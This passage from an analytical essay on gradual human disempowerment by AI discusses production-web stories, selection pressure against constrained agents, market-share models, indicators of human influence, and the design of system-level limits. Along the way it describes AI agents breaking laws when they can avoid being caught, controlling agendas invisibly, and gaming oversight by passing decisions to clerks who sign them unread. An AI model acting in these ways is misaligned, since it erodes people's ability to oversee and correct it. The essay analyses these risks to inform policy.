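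If the designer measured users' attitudes instead, the penalty would have been close to zero for Facebook and small but probably detectable for X. The designer would also need survey answers, since clicks don't show how warmly someone feels about the other party. A collective effect that worked through politicians and journalists would not appear in any single user's comparison.

The platforms had access to far more data than outsiders did. The 2020 experiments needed Meta's cooperation, while Piccardi and colleagues did not need X's because they worked in the user's browser. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to some data and to offer users a feed that isn't based on profiling. The experiments suggest that offering such a feed may do less than its supporters hope, because turning the algorithm off changed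 attitudes very little on either company's platforms. Demoting hostile posts did more, but someone has to decide what counts as hostile, and that is a value judgment.

### How far the comparison goes

Pricing software is evidence for one part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Business owners adopted it separately, for their own benefit, and in small markets customers paid more only once every owner had it. Recommendation feeds are weaker evidence because their measured effects on politics are small and inconsistent.

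Neither case involves the kind of loss of control that matters for gradual disempowerment. A driver who pays 4 cents more for a litre of petrol loses money but keeps their vote and their job. The station's owner gains from the higher price, so the software mostly transfers money from one group of people to another. Most firms that adopt such software let it run without human intervention, according to its developers, but they can still intervene or switch it off. Recommendation feeds that cool a voter's feelings about the other party by 2 points don't take away that person's ability to vote.

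In both cases, people outside the system could also respond. Economists studied the prices, tenants sued, prosecutors negotiated and legislatures passed laws. The responses were slow and the laws leave gaps, but none of these people depended on pricing software or feeds to do their work. Kulveit and colleagues describe a situation in which courts, legislatures and researchers delegate their work to AI at the same time as the firms they are supposed to check do. Evidence from petrol prices doesn't show how well those institutions would correct a problem they shared.

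## Would penalised agents survive competition?

Suppose a developer solves the measurement problems and sells an agent with a working per-agent penalty. In the permit office, the agent leaves every tenth application to a clerk and declines to take over planning decisions. A rival developer sells an agent without the penalty, which does all the work and costs less to run. The next town buys the rival's agent and cuts its permit fees. Builders move their projects there, which gives the first town a reason to switch. The penalty could work perfectly in every agent that has it and still protect very little, because customers would choose agents without it.

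### The production web

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, illustrates this process with a fictional story. Software companies sell assistants that help managers make more profitable decisions, and the managers find that the software can do almost all of their work. Another company adapts the software to engineering, including improving the management software. Firms that insist on human workers can't match the prices of automated firms, so they automate or close. For years most people benefit, because goods become cheaper and many workers who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay, sometimes enough to retire on.

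The automated firms prefer to deal with one another because they negotiate faster. Eventually firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and robotic manufacturing can supply everything the others need. Critch and Russell call this closed loop a production web. It no longer depends on human workers or customers, so its members lose nothing by using up farmland or drinking water that people need. Auditors can't follow what the firms do, and company boards can't tell whether the firms still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that the web is harmful, people rely on it for their basic needs and can't safely shut it down.

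An impact penalty would apply late in the story, because an agent that drains a reservoir changes the world a great deal. But by then people have already lost control, through handovers they asked for. In 2023, Critch and Russell described impact limits as preliminary and little tried in real settings. They recommend such limits for a different kind of risk, in which one team's product has larger effects than the team expected. For the production web, where no single company is responsible, they call for regulation and worldwide oversight.

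Another proposal is that agents should act more cautiously the more copies of them are running. If a bot persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park, that person gets a pleasant walk, but a million copies giving the same advice would fill the park. This would help with the payroll department, where each agent's effect is too small to measure, because every copy would take the others into account. In a competitive market, however, the most popular agent would become the most cautious and so lose customers to its rivals.

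Critch told earlier versions of the story in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In one version companies automate management first, and in another engineering. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up with their customers. Countries with loose rules then attract the automated companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. All the versions end the same way. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Critch therefore expects that correcting or shutting down particular AI systems or companies "will not be enough", but still considers work on individual agents valuable and arguably necessary.

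Critics of the story have asked why the companies' owners end up with so little. If each company's AI served its shareholders, it would warn them of the danger and pay out the profits. On this view, the story describes the ordinary alignment problem, in which AI fails to do what its owners want. Critch has replied that the boards tell their AI to stop consulting them because meetings slow the company down, and that each board wishes the others wouldn't do this. The critics answer that an AI that stays loyal only under constant supervision was never properly aligned. They seem to be right about the final catastrophe, which is hard to explain if the owners are still in control. But an AI that is perfectly loyal to the owners could still take over every manager's and worker's job, which is enough for most people to lose influence.

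### Selection among agents

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) puts the argument in evolutionary terms. Natural selection occurs, with or without genes, wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Web browsers evolved this way, as companies copied the features users liked and Internet Explorer died out when its users left. Hendrycks expects the same of AI agents, because companies will adapt them to different jobs, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever sells.

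Hendrycks expects agents with weaker constraints to do better in general. For example, suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law on the rare occasions when that would be profitable. An impact penalty is a similar constraint because it discourages some profitable actions. Hendrycks also expects people to reduce their oversight gradually, because checking an agent's work begins to look like a waste of money once the agent has needed no correction for months.

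Hendrycks argues that competition has already eroded safety, citing the contrast between Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and later systems. People could inspect Deep Blue's rules, whereas modern systems learn for themselves and are much harder to understand. Developers gave up some transparency for performance. But the newer systems could also do far more, so we can't infer from this comparison how a penalised agent would fare against an otherwise equal rival. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the selection argument but draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, so it adds little independent support.

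Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to firms and states. A firm that keeps strict human oversight will make decisions more slowly than one that gives AI real authority. It must also pay minimum wages and social contributions for the people it employs, while employers have few comparable obligations for AI. Firms that expect to automate a job soon also have less reason to train people for it, which makes automation harder to avoid later. Governments worry about falling behind rival states in defence and economic planning. They may also prefer AI because human officials can build up power of their own or challenge orders they think are wrong.

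Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more a limit costs a firm, the more the firm gains by getting round it. If only some countries adopt limits, the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least influence.

### A model of market share

A small model shows how quickly penalised agents could lose ground. Let s₀ be their share of the market at the start, and let f be the factor by which they grow in each round, divided by the factor for their rivals. If the rivals double in size and f is 0.95, the penalised agents grow to 1.9 times their size. After t rounds their share is

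s_t = s₀ · f^t / (s₀ · f^t + 1 − s₀)

Suppose penalised agents start with 90 per cent of the market and f is 0.95. Their share falls to 50 per cent after about 43 rounds and to 5 per cent after about 100. If a round is a quarter of a year, they lose their majority in less than eleven years. If a rule imposes the same handicap on everyone, f is 1 and their share stays at 90 per cent, however large the handicap.

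The result is very sensitive to f. If f is 0.99, the penalised agents' share takes about 219 rounds to fall to 50 per cent. A handicap of 5 per cent could also apply only to the growth rate, which would be much milder than in the first example. If the rivals grow by 10 per cent a round and the penalised agents by 9.5 per cent, the fall takes about 482 rounds.

The model assumes that the handicap compounds. This is reasonable if developers use their revenue to build better agents, but less so if each town needs only one agent and rarely replaces it. The model also assumes that f never changes, but some buyers might always prefer cautious agents and sustain a small market for them.

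The model also assumes that nobody removes a penalty, which makes the decline too slow. If owners remove it from 2 per cent of the penalised agents in each round, the share falls to 50 per cent after about 17 rounds instead of 43. Removal may be the greater danger in practice, since a manager can change a setting much faster than a cautious company can go out of business.

### How large is the handicap?

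There is little direct evidence about f. Even its direction varies in experiments with impact penalties: penalised agents in SafeLife earned more reward than unpenalised ones on some tasks and less on others. Gan and Gan's simulation is closer to the permit office. In the simulation, keeping human checkers competent raised an organisation's costs by about 15 per cent with the best automated checker but did not raise them with weaker ones, so the handicap may grow as AI improves.

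The effect of such a cost on a firm depends on its market. Suppose a firm has revenue of 100 and costs of 90, of which 9 go on checking and on the errors that slip through. If those 9 rise by 15 per cent, the firm's profit falls from 10 to 8.65. If firms grow only by reinvesting their profits, those using penalised agents might grow by 8.65 per cent a year and their rivals by 10 per cent. At those rates, the 8.65 per cent group would take about 178 years to fall from 90 to 50 per cent of the market. But if the products are identical and customers always choose the cheapest, a firm with even this small disadvantage could lose most of its customers within months. Competition should therefore select much more strongly among online shops than among permit offices, since a town has only one permit office.

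Customers don't always prefer the less restricted system. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a small language model trained to follow instructions over those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. But that training made the model more useful to its users. A penalty that leaves planning decisions to clerks mainly benefits other residents, and the high ratings users gave to potentially disempowering conversations suggest that few would choose it for their own sake.

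Some employers instead push teams to use AI before hiring people. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that teams asking for more people must first show why AI couldn't do the work. One example doesn't show how common such policies are, but an employer with this policy would have little use for an agent that gave work back to people.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of leading AI companies also write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported the launch on 28 July, and the letter later reached 1,171 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

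The signatories are well placed to know, although it also suits them to blame the race rather than their employers' decisions. The letter is about the speed of AI research, so it is only indirect evidence about towns and their clerks. But if leading AI companies feel unable to slow down alone, a small firm whose penalty puts it at a disadvantage is probably even less able to. At least one signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, thinks some voluntary cooperation is possible. He wants the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

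### AI that acts for its user

Some alignment researchers believe that corrigible AI would prevent gradual disempowerment. Such AI accepts correction and acts as a part of its user rather than as an agent with its own plans. They compare it to a prosthetic leg, whose wearer still does the walking, whereas a passenger in a sedan chair is carried by others. If AI were always like the leg, people could hand over work without losing influence.

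In the permit office, this is true of the manager, who can now do the work of ten clerks. The clerks may have corrigible assistants at home, but these don't restore the influence the clerks had when the office couldn't run without them.

A related hope is that everyone will have an AI representative to bargain for them. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that could advocate faithfully for people and keep up with competition. But one of them has since argued that even perfectly loyal representatives might not solve collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. Suppose two towns gain 8 each if both keep their clerks. If only one automates, it gains 10 and the other gains 4. If both automate, they gain 5 each. Each town gains more by automating, whatever the other does, so a loyal adviser will recommend it to each, and both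 will end up with 5 instead of 8.

The representatives could avoid this if they could make a binding agreement and check that both towns kept to it. In the pricing experiments, small groups of AI agents cooperated to keep prices high, but five DeepSeek agents barely managed it, which is discouraging for agreements among thousands of towns. The author who raised the objection is also unsure and thinks the answer depends on whether collective action becomes easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. In an arms race, very capable AI diplomats might negotiate a treaty, or they might compete to issue threats that nobody could withdraw.

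Optimists reply that an agreement would need only a few parties. A handful of governments have power over most of the AI industry, and honest AI advisers would warn them of any disaster that would kill their leaders along with everyone else. The nuclear powers have so far avoided destroying one another under similar conditions. This reply is strong if the danger is extinction, but weaker if it is a slow loss of human influence, which may never look like an emergency and may even suit the people in government.

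David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, gave further reasons for doubt in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He expects governments to keep the most capable AI for themselves, because citizens could use it to organise a coup or very effective protests. He also expects competition to stop politicians from keeping any promise to leave humans in charge, whichever party wins. Even if countries did coordinate, he argues, they would have to keep spending resources on policing those who broke the agreement, much as a body does on fighting cancer.

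Duvenaud also doubts that owning the AI economy would protect people. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections, yet most of the wealth it created went to others. The precedent is rather mild, since Duvenaud thinks the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer. Duvenaud put the probability of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, but admitted having no decisive argument that people couldn't keep receiving a small share of the economy's income forever.

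### Resistance and national differences

So far the argument has treated people mainly as buyers and owners. Jedlička, whose critique of gradual scenarios appeared in August 2026, expects them to become political opponents early on as well. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, so if enough of them believe that very powerful AI is coming, they may force a change of course before it arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". Forecasting gradual disempowerment could therefore help to prevent it.

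Workers have resisted new technology before, though seldom successfully. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. American screenwriters, who demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike, are a more hopeful example. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. But the screenwriters had leverage because the studios still needed them. Jedlička also expects people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry to defend it, and accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

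Differences between countries are another reason to doubt a single worldwide decline. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States and a longer tradition of protecting workers, while the Chinese government tightly controls how companies deploy AI. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results.

In the market model, however, these differences allow selection to work, because a strict country is in the same position as the penalised agents. It can protect its home market by requiring every agent sold there to have the penalty, which makes f equal to 1 within its borders, but its exporters and army would still face rivals abroad. A large country that trades little could probably keep its rules for a long time, while a small one that depends on exports might have to give them up.

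Jedlička doesn't say under what conditions resistance would succeed, and allows that gradual disempowerment could proceed for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

### When caution pays

Competition can also reward caution. Critch's 2021 post mentions policy research that found historical precedents for races to the top as well as races to the bottom. Liability is one way to start a race to the top. Suppose that each year an agent without a penalty earns its owner 5 more than a penalised one, but has a 2 per cent chance of causing damage for which a court would award 300. The expected cost is 6 a year, so the penalised agent is the better purchase.

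Reputation can have a similar effect. A company may prefer to do business with an agent that it knows won't cheat, so having fewer options can help the agent compete. Hendrycks agrees that developers have some economic incentives to make AI safer, but thinks the demand for performance outweighs them.

Governments could also buy only penalised agents. If governments account for 20 per cent of the market, penalised agents will keep at least that share, however large their competitive disadvantage.

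Liability and reputation give the most support to penalties on ordinary side effects. An office will pay more for an agent that doesn't delete the wrong files, and it may be able to sue if the agent deletes them. A small loss of human influence gives nobody an obvious claim for damages. In Critch's story, people can't build a legal case against the automated companies because competition law is concerned with the welfare of consumers, who are getting cheap goods. The clerk would have a similar difficulty, since the manager asked the agent to take over the work and the applicants get their licences sooner.

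Public purchasing seems more promising, because a government can pay for a benefit that no individual customer would buy. But a town short of money would be tempted to drop the requirement, unless a tax, a permit scheme or a common rule put neighbouring towns in the same position.

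## Could limits be set on the whole system instead of each agent?

A system-level constraint limits the combined effect of all AI use in a sector or society. Fishing quotas work similarly. Even if each boat takes few fish, a growing number of boats can empty a sea, so many governments cap the total catch and stop all fishing once the boats reach the cap.

To limit AI across a whole sector, a government would choose an indicator of human influence, set a threshold for it, and make a rule that binds every AI user in the sector once the threshold is reached. Suppose a region has ten thousand permit offices and each decides 100 planning applications a year. The indicator is the share of those million decisions that people make, and the threshold is 30 per cent. Once people make only 300,000 of them, no office may hand more planning work to AI unless another office takes some back.

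Officials would only have to count decisions, without working out each agent's share of the loss of human influence. But the count protects people only if it tracks how much influence they actually have, so most of the difficulty would be in finding an indicator that does.

The threshold also needs a margin, because planning skills might have a tipping point, like shared knowledge in the MIT model. Suppose recovery becomes impossible once people make fewer than 20 per cent of the decisions. If their share is falling by 4 points a year, and officials need two and a half years to gather the figures and act, the share will fall by 10 points in that time, so the threshold must be at least 30 per cent. Nobody knows whether planning has a tipping point, or where it would be.

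### Indicators for the economy, politics and culture

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and ordinary capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision.

National accounts don't separate AI in this way. When an office replaces a clerk with a licensed agent, part of the clerk's wage becomes revenue for a software company, and statisticians record it like any other software sale. They do publish labour's share of national income, which should fall if AI replaces workers, but it can also fall because firms raise their margins, as the German petrol stations did. Companies seldom disclose whether a person or a program made a decision. The website *Tracking AI Influence* is meant to collect indicators of this kind, and it will be more useful once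 the underlying figures exist.

For politics, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still follow the law unaided. They would also track AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how much democratic procedures still affect what governments do. On the general health of democracy, *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* reports that 28 per cent of the world's people (2.3 billion of 8.2 billion) lived in democracies in 2024, down from 52 per cent in 2016. In 2024, 45 countries were becoming more autocratic and 19 more democratic.

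These figures are a poor trigger for a limit on AI because they don't isolate AI's contribution, and for much of the period most governments had no AI worth delegating to. They can also jump when a single country is reclassified. Reclassifying India would move the share by about 18 percentage points.

Participation is another indicator that is easy to measure, but the number of comments a town receives on a planning proposal could rise while people's influence falls. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues imagine a consultation that verifies everyone's identity, so that nobody can comment under a false name. Officials have long treated a well-argued comment as a sign that its author cares and knows something about the subject. Once AI writes most comments, a good argument is no longer a sign of either, and officials can misread what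 the public wants even though a real person submitted every comment.

### More than half of uploads, 3 per cent of streams

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much widely consumed content AI creates and how common close relationships with AI have become. Music has unusually good data. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which make up more than half of all uploads on peak days. But they get only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and in 2025 Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of the streams of such tracks were fraudulent. If that maximum still applies, genuine listening to AI music is 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams.

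A legal cap of 20 per cent on AI music would therefore already be exceeded if it counted uploads, but would have no effect for years if it counted streams. Listeners' libraries provide a third indicator. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57 per cent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library. In a survey of streaming users in eight countries, 74 per cent thought they had none. These are different groups of people, and one track in a large library is not much, but the gap suggests that listeners wouldn't notice the spread of AI music by themselves.

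Streams seem the best of the three measures for human influence over culture, because a song has to be heard to influence anyone. Uploads matter more to an unknown musician trying to get noticed. But AI tracks' share of streams is low partly because Deezer already limits them by keeping them out of its recommendations. A legislator who took the 3 per cent share as proof that no limit was needed could remove the limit that helped keep it low.

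### Counting who can decide

Most of these indicators suit only one sector. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, proposes three that apply wherever a group makes decisions. They rely on social choice theory, the mathematics of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle a matter if its members agree, and it is minimal if losing any member would leave it unable to do so. The three indicators are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and who belongs to them.

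For example, on a town planning board with five members and majority rule, any three members can decide, so there are ten minimal coalitions, one for each way to choose three people from five. The table shows what happens as the town gives seats to AI systems.

| Seats held by AI | Wholly human | Mixed | Wholly AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
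| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first AI member removes six of the ten wholly human coalitions, although people still hold 80 per cent of the seats. With two AI members, the three people can still decide anything if they all agree. With three, the AI members can decide anything without the two remaining people, who need at least one AI's vote to decide anything themselves. A rule requiring at least one wholly human minimal coalition would allow the second AI member but not the third.

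The size of the minimal coalitions is three in every row, so it doesn't distinguish between the rows. It becomes useful when people leave and nobody replaces them. If the town abolishes two of the five seats, any two of the remaining three people can decide. Every minimal coalition is still human, but its size has fallen from three to two.

Moon and Boudreaux call this shrinking of the human electorate disenfranchisement, and they call it AI enfranchisement when AI systems join the groups that decide. Their other route is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that reach people. In their model, the process ends when a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. On the board, that coalition could be one AI member whose vote settles everything. A human dictator would also fit this description, so it matters who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are.

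The table also treats every vote as independent. If the two AI members in the third row run on the same model and always vote together, they need to persuade only one of the three people to win a vote, while all three people must agree to outvote them.

### What happens before the vote

Now suppose people hold all five seats again, and an AI chooses which plans for an empty site they see. Two members like housing best, then a park, then a car park. The other two like the park best, then the car park, then housing, and the fifth member likes the car park best, then housing, then the park. In votes between two plans, housing beats the park 3 to 2, the park beats the car park 4 to 1, and the car park beats housing 3 to 2.

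An AI that chooses which two of the three plans the board votes on can therefore get any of the three results. It gets housing by leaving out the car park, the park by leaving out housing, and the car park by leaving out the park. All ten minimal coalitions still consist only of humans, and every member votes freely. Boudreaux says in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that such control would be "practically invisible", because people never learn of the options the AI excluded.

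An AI can also influence people's decisions without hiding anything. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomized trial with 50 specialists in inferring causes from data. Each analysed a dataset with an AI agent and recommended whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it. A coin flip, which the specialists didn't know about, determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour on four analytical choices and the final recommendation. The agent then made the best honest case for that option.

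The specialists went along with the agent on 86 per cent of the analytical choices, where chance would give 50. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, about 17 percentage points, and it was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on the analytical choices correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. More than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

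None of the specialists had necessarily made a mistake, since both options were defensible every time. The trial was also small, and it doesn't show whether they were persuaded or simply went along. Even so, a count of who made the recommendations would have shown that people made all of them. If one model leaned the same way in ten thousand offices, it could shift a whole region's planning decisions in one direction without making any of those decisions itself.

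### The limits on offer

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in the decisive coalitions of high-stakes fields, such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. The minimum would differ between fields.

Other proposals reserve certain decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on AI owning assets or participating in markets. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me*, an essay on American democracy, proposes keeping AI-mediated decisions under an identifiable human authority and making them open enough for people to challenge. This would help a rejected applicant find out who is responsible, but it wouldn't limit how many rejections the AI writes.

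Somebody has to decide what goes on the reserved list. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) studies how a society could derive collective consent from the consent of individuals. One of its examples is an energy grid whose operators must settle which actions the system may take without human approval. Society rules out only the indefensible options and leaves the rest open, rather than picking a single winner as in an election. This makes disagreement about values explicit but does not remove it. Suppose 90 per cent of residents would let an AI decide dog licences and 35 per cent would let it decide demolition orders. If the AI needs the consent of half the residents to decide a matter, only demolition orders stay with people, but if it needs 95 per cent, dog licences do too.

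Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want to restrict how much AI systems can do on their own in government. They also recommend safety thresholds that apply once AI reaches certain capabilities, records of decisions, and simulations, run before AI is introduced, of how institutions would cope. Finally, they want governments to buy AI from a variety of suppliers. This is directly relevant to the biased agent, because offices that use different models are less likely to share one model's bias.

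Finally, Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. This depends partly on fallback capacity, but Boudreaux gives other reasons why power might be hard to recover. AI systems already in control would have to hand it back, and removing them from many connected institutions would be costly and complex. A serious test in the permit office would therefore involve more than checking whether a clerk can still judge a planning application. The town would also check whether the agent's contract allows it to be switched off for a week, then switch it off and see whether the neighbouring offices that exchange files with it can still deal with a person.

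### What governments require so far

Existing rules mostly apply to one use of AI at a time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues examine the European Union's AI Act, a risk-management framework from the US standards agency NIST, and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and assessments of their effect on fundamental rights. The NIST framework is voluntary. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues credit these instruments with real advances for individual systems, including records of decisions and ways to contest them, but find only limited tools for assessing what many systems do together. Ten thousand offices could each supervise their own agent properly while humans still lost control of planning as a whole.

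The California and New York laws on shared pricing software come closer to limiting the whole system, because they address the combined effect of several firms' decisions. But they target common software and certain agreements, and do not limit the total amount of automated pricing.

Britain has made the broadest official statement of the aim. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, Andy Burnham called on nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency next year. The compact would require four guardrails: AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong; developers disclose risks and report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and the public can be confident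 that AI is a force for good. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

So far this is only a call for an agreement, and it imposes no duty on anyone. It is mainly a response to the prospect of AI that improves itself without human direction, which is closer to an active loss of control than to a gradual one. The agent in the permit office would easily pass the first guardrail because it does what the manager wants and the manager can step in. A compact that set a minimum level of human participation would go further, and the G20 would be a good place to negotiate one because its members include most of the largest economies.

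### Adoption is not disempowerment

In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, David Krueger objects that many proposed indicators of disempowerment don't separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they may have lost nothing important, and many people would see it as a great benefit. Boudreaux, who studies the loss of agency professionally, says that AI has in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to build.

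A cap on the share of code that AI writes would stop a hobbyist from making a game as readily as it would stop a bank from automating its loan decisions. The planning threshold is better because it counts decisions rather than use, but it has a milder form of the same fault. It would count two officers equally as people who decide, even if one asks an AI to search old files before making up their own mind, and has probably gained influence, while the other signs whatever the AI drafts and has lost it.

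Krueger suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews, people's own reports of feeling disempowered, and tests of whether they can predict what a system will do. In Krueger's example, an artist who can realise a particular vision is more empowered than one who prompts an AI and picks from the results. An inspector could test whether officials are rubber-stamping an AI's decisions by sending them cases they should reject.

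Such planted cases are more informative than the rate at which people overrule the AI, which Boudreaux lists among the trends to watch. Suppose an officer reviews 1,000 AI decisions a month and overrules ten. The AI may have made ten errors, all of which the officer caught, or 100, of which the officer missed 90. If the inspector plants 20 bad decisions, the officer should catch nearly all of them if the AI made ten errors, and about two if it made 100. One reader of Krueger's post replied that planted cases would detect mainly the failures an inspector can foresee. They would also miss officials who notice an error but say nothing for fear of liability, or whose employer takes months to respond.

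### Targets and signatures

Once a threshold has consequences, people have a reason to meet it with as little effort as they can. A record label near its limit on fully AI-generated tracks could add a human backing singer to each one so that it counts as AI-assisted. If the limit counted uploads, a hostile company could push the whole sector over it by uploading rubbish. The planning board could meet a minimum for human presence by appointing people who always vote with the AI. An office could raise its share of human decisions by splitting one large application that a person decides into five small ones.

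Governments would game indicators too. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) warns that public agencies might use AI for "scrutability theater", producing better-looking justifications while carrying on much as before. Broughel's remedy is to hold agencies accountable for outcomes. This is sensible for outcomes such as cleaner air, but the outcome that matters here is people's influence, and we would still have to choose an indicator for that.

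Requirements for human approval are especially easy to satisfy in form only. An officer who works 150 hours a month and must sign 1,000 decisions has nine minutes for each. If AI makes the office ten times as productive, the officer has 54 seconds. The office could still report, without breaking the rule, that a person approved every decision. A participation threshold would have to include a minimum time per decision, and probably planted test cases too. Even this might not be enough, since the specialists in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial were doing the analysis themselves and still followed the coin.

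These problems are a stronger argument against relying on any single number than against setting limits. Several indicators are harder to game at once, particularly if the regulator changes the planted cases and doesn't announce which offices it will inspect. These checks cost money, and the regulator needs staff who can recognise a bad planning decision without asking an AI.

### Who holds the limit in place

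A limit also has to cover most competitors, or those it covers will lose customers to the rest, as a lone penalised agent would. Large states or groups of states would therefore have to set it. To enforce a cap on automated decisions, a state would need to see who uses AI and for what, license some uses and shut down others. It could use the same powers to favour its supporters' firms or to keep AI from opposition parties. If the law exempted the state's own agencies, as security services would surely request, the limit could reduce citizens' and firms' use of AI without restricting the government's.

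Kulveit and colleagues also describe how protecting people in one system places a greater burden on another. A government could tax automated firms and pay the money to people who have lost their wages. A household that used to earn 60 and now receives 60 from the state can buy as much as before, but its income depends on political decisions and it no longer has any work to withhold. Human influence over the government then matters more than it did. The automated firms have a strong incentive to spend part of their growing wealth on changing the tax, either by lobbying or by influencing the culture that shapes how people vote.

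Tracking the sectors separately could hide this. The economic indicator would look healthy because household income would stay at 60, even though the household had become much more exposed to a change of government. This shift is riskier than it would have been in 2016 because fewer people now live in democracies.

Such limits can be worth having even if they are only stopgaps, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. If a threshold on planning decisions lasted fifteen years before pressure from firms and rival countries ended it, the region would still have officers who knew how to plan.

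### From a common limit to an agent's objective

These limits still have to be applied to individual agents, and the most direct way is to withhold permission. If demolition orders are on the reserved list, the town's software can reject one from an agent, and the agent's objective doesn't have to change.

A cap on quantity is harder to pass down, because an agent doesn't know how many decisions the others are taking. The regulator could solve this by charging a price, p, for each decision that an AI makes. An agent's objective would then be

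U = u − p · n

where u is the value of its work and n is the number of decisions it takes over. This has the same form as the penalty with which Armstrong and Levinstein began, but the weight comes from the state of the whole sector. Suppose the savings from automating a planning decision range evenly from 0 to 10 across the region. With no price, the offices automate everything. With a price of 3, they leave the 30 per cent of decisions that save less than 3 to people, which just meets the threshold. If better AI doubles all the savings, the regulator has to raise the price to 6. Dividing a fixed impact budget among the agents would achieve much the same, provided that the shares added up to the cap.

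An agent in this scheme never has to estimate its own effect on human influence, which was practically zero for the payroll department. Its competitors pay the same price, so it doesn't lose customers to them by paying. But like a fixed penalty on handovers, the price leaves people with the decisions that are least worth automating, so the scheme would still need a reserved list.

It also matters whether the charge falls on the agent or the office. If it lowers the agent's own score, the agent benefits from presenting its decisions as drafts and finding a clerk who will sign them unread. It would be safer to charge the office and have an outside body do the counting. Neither the regional indicator nor the findings of an outside review should be part of the agent's objective. When the office is charged, the manager decides which work justifies the charge, and the agent only has to respect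 the reserved list and report accurately what it has done.
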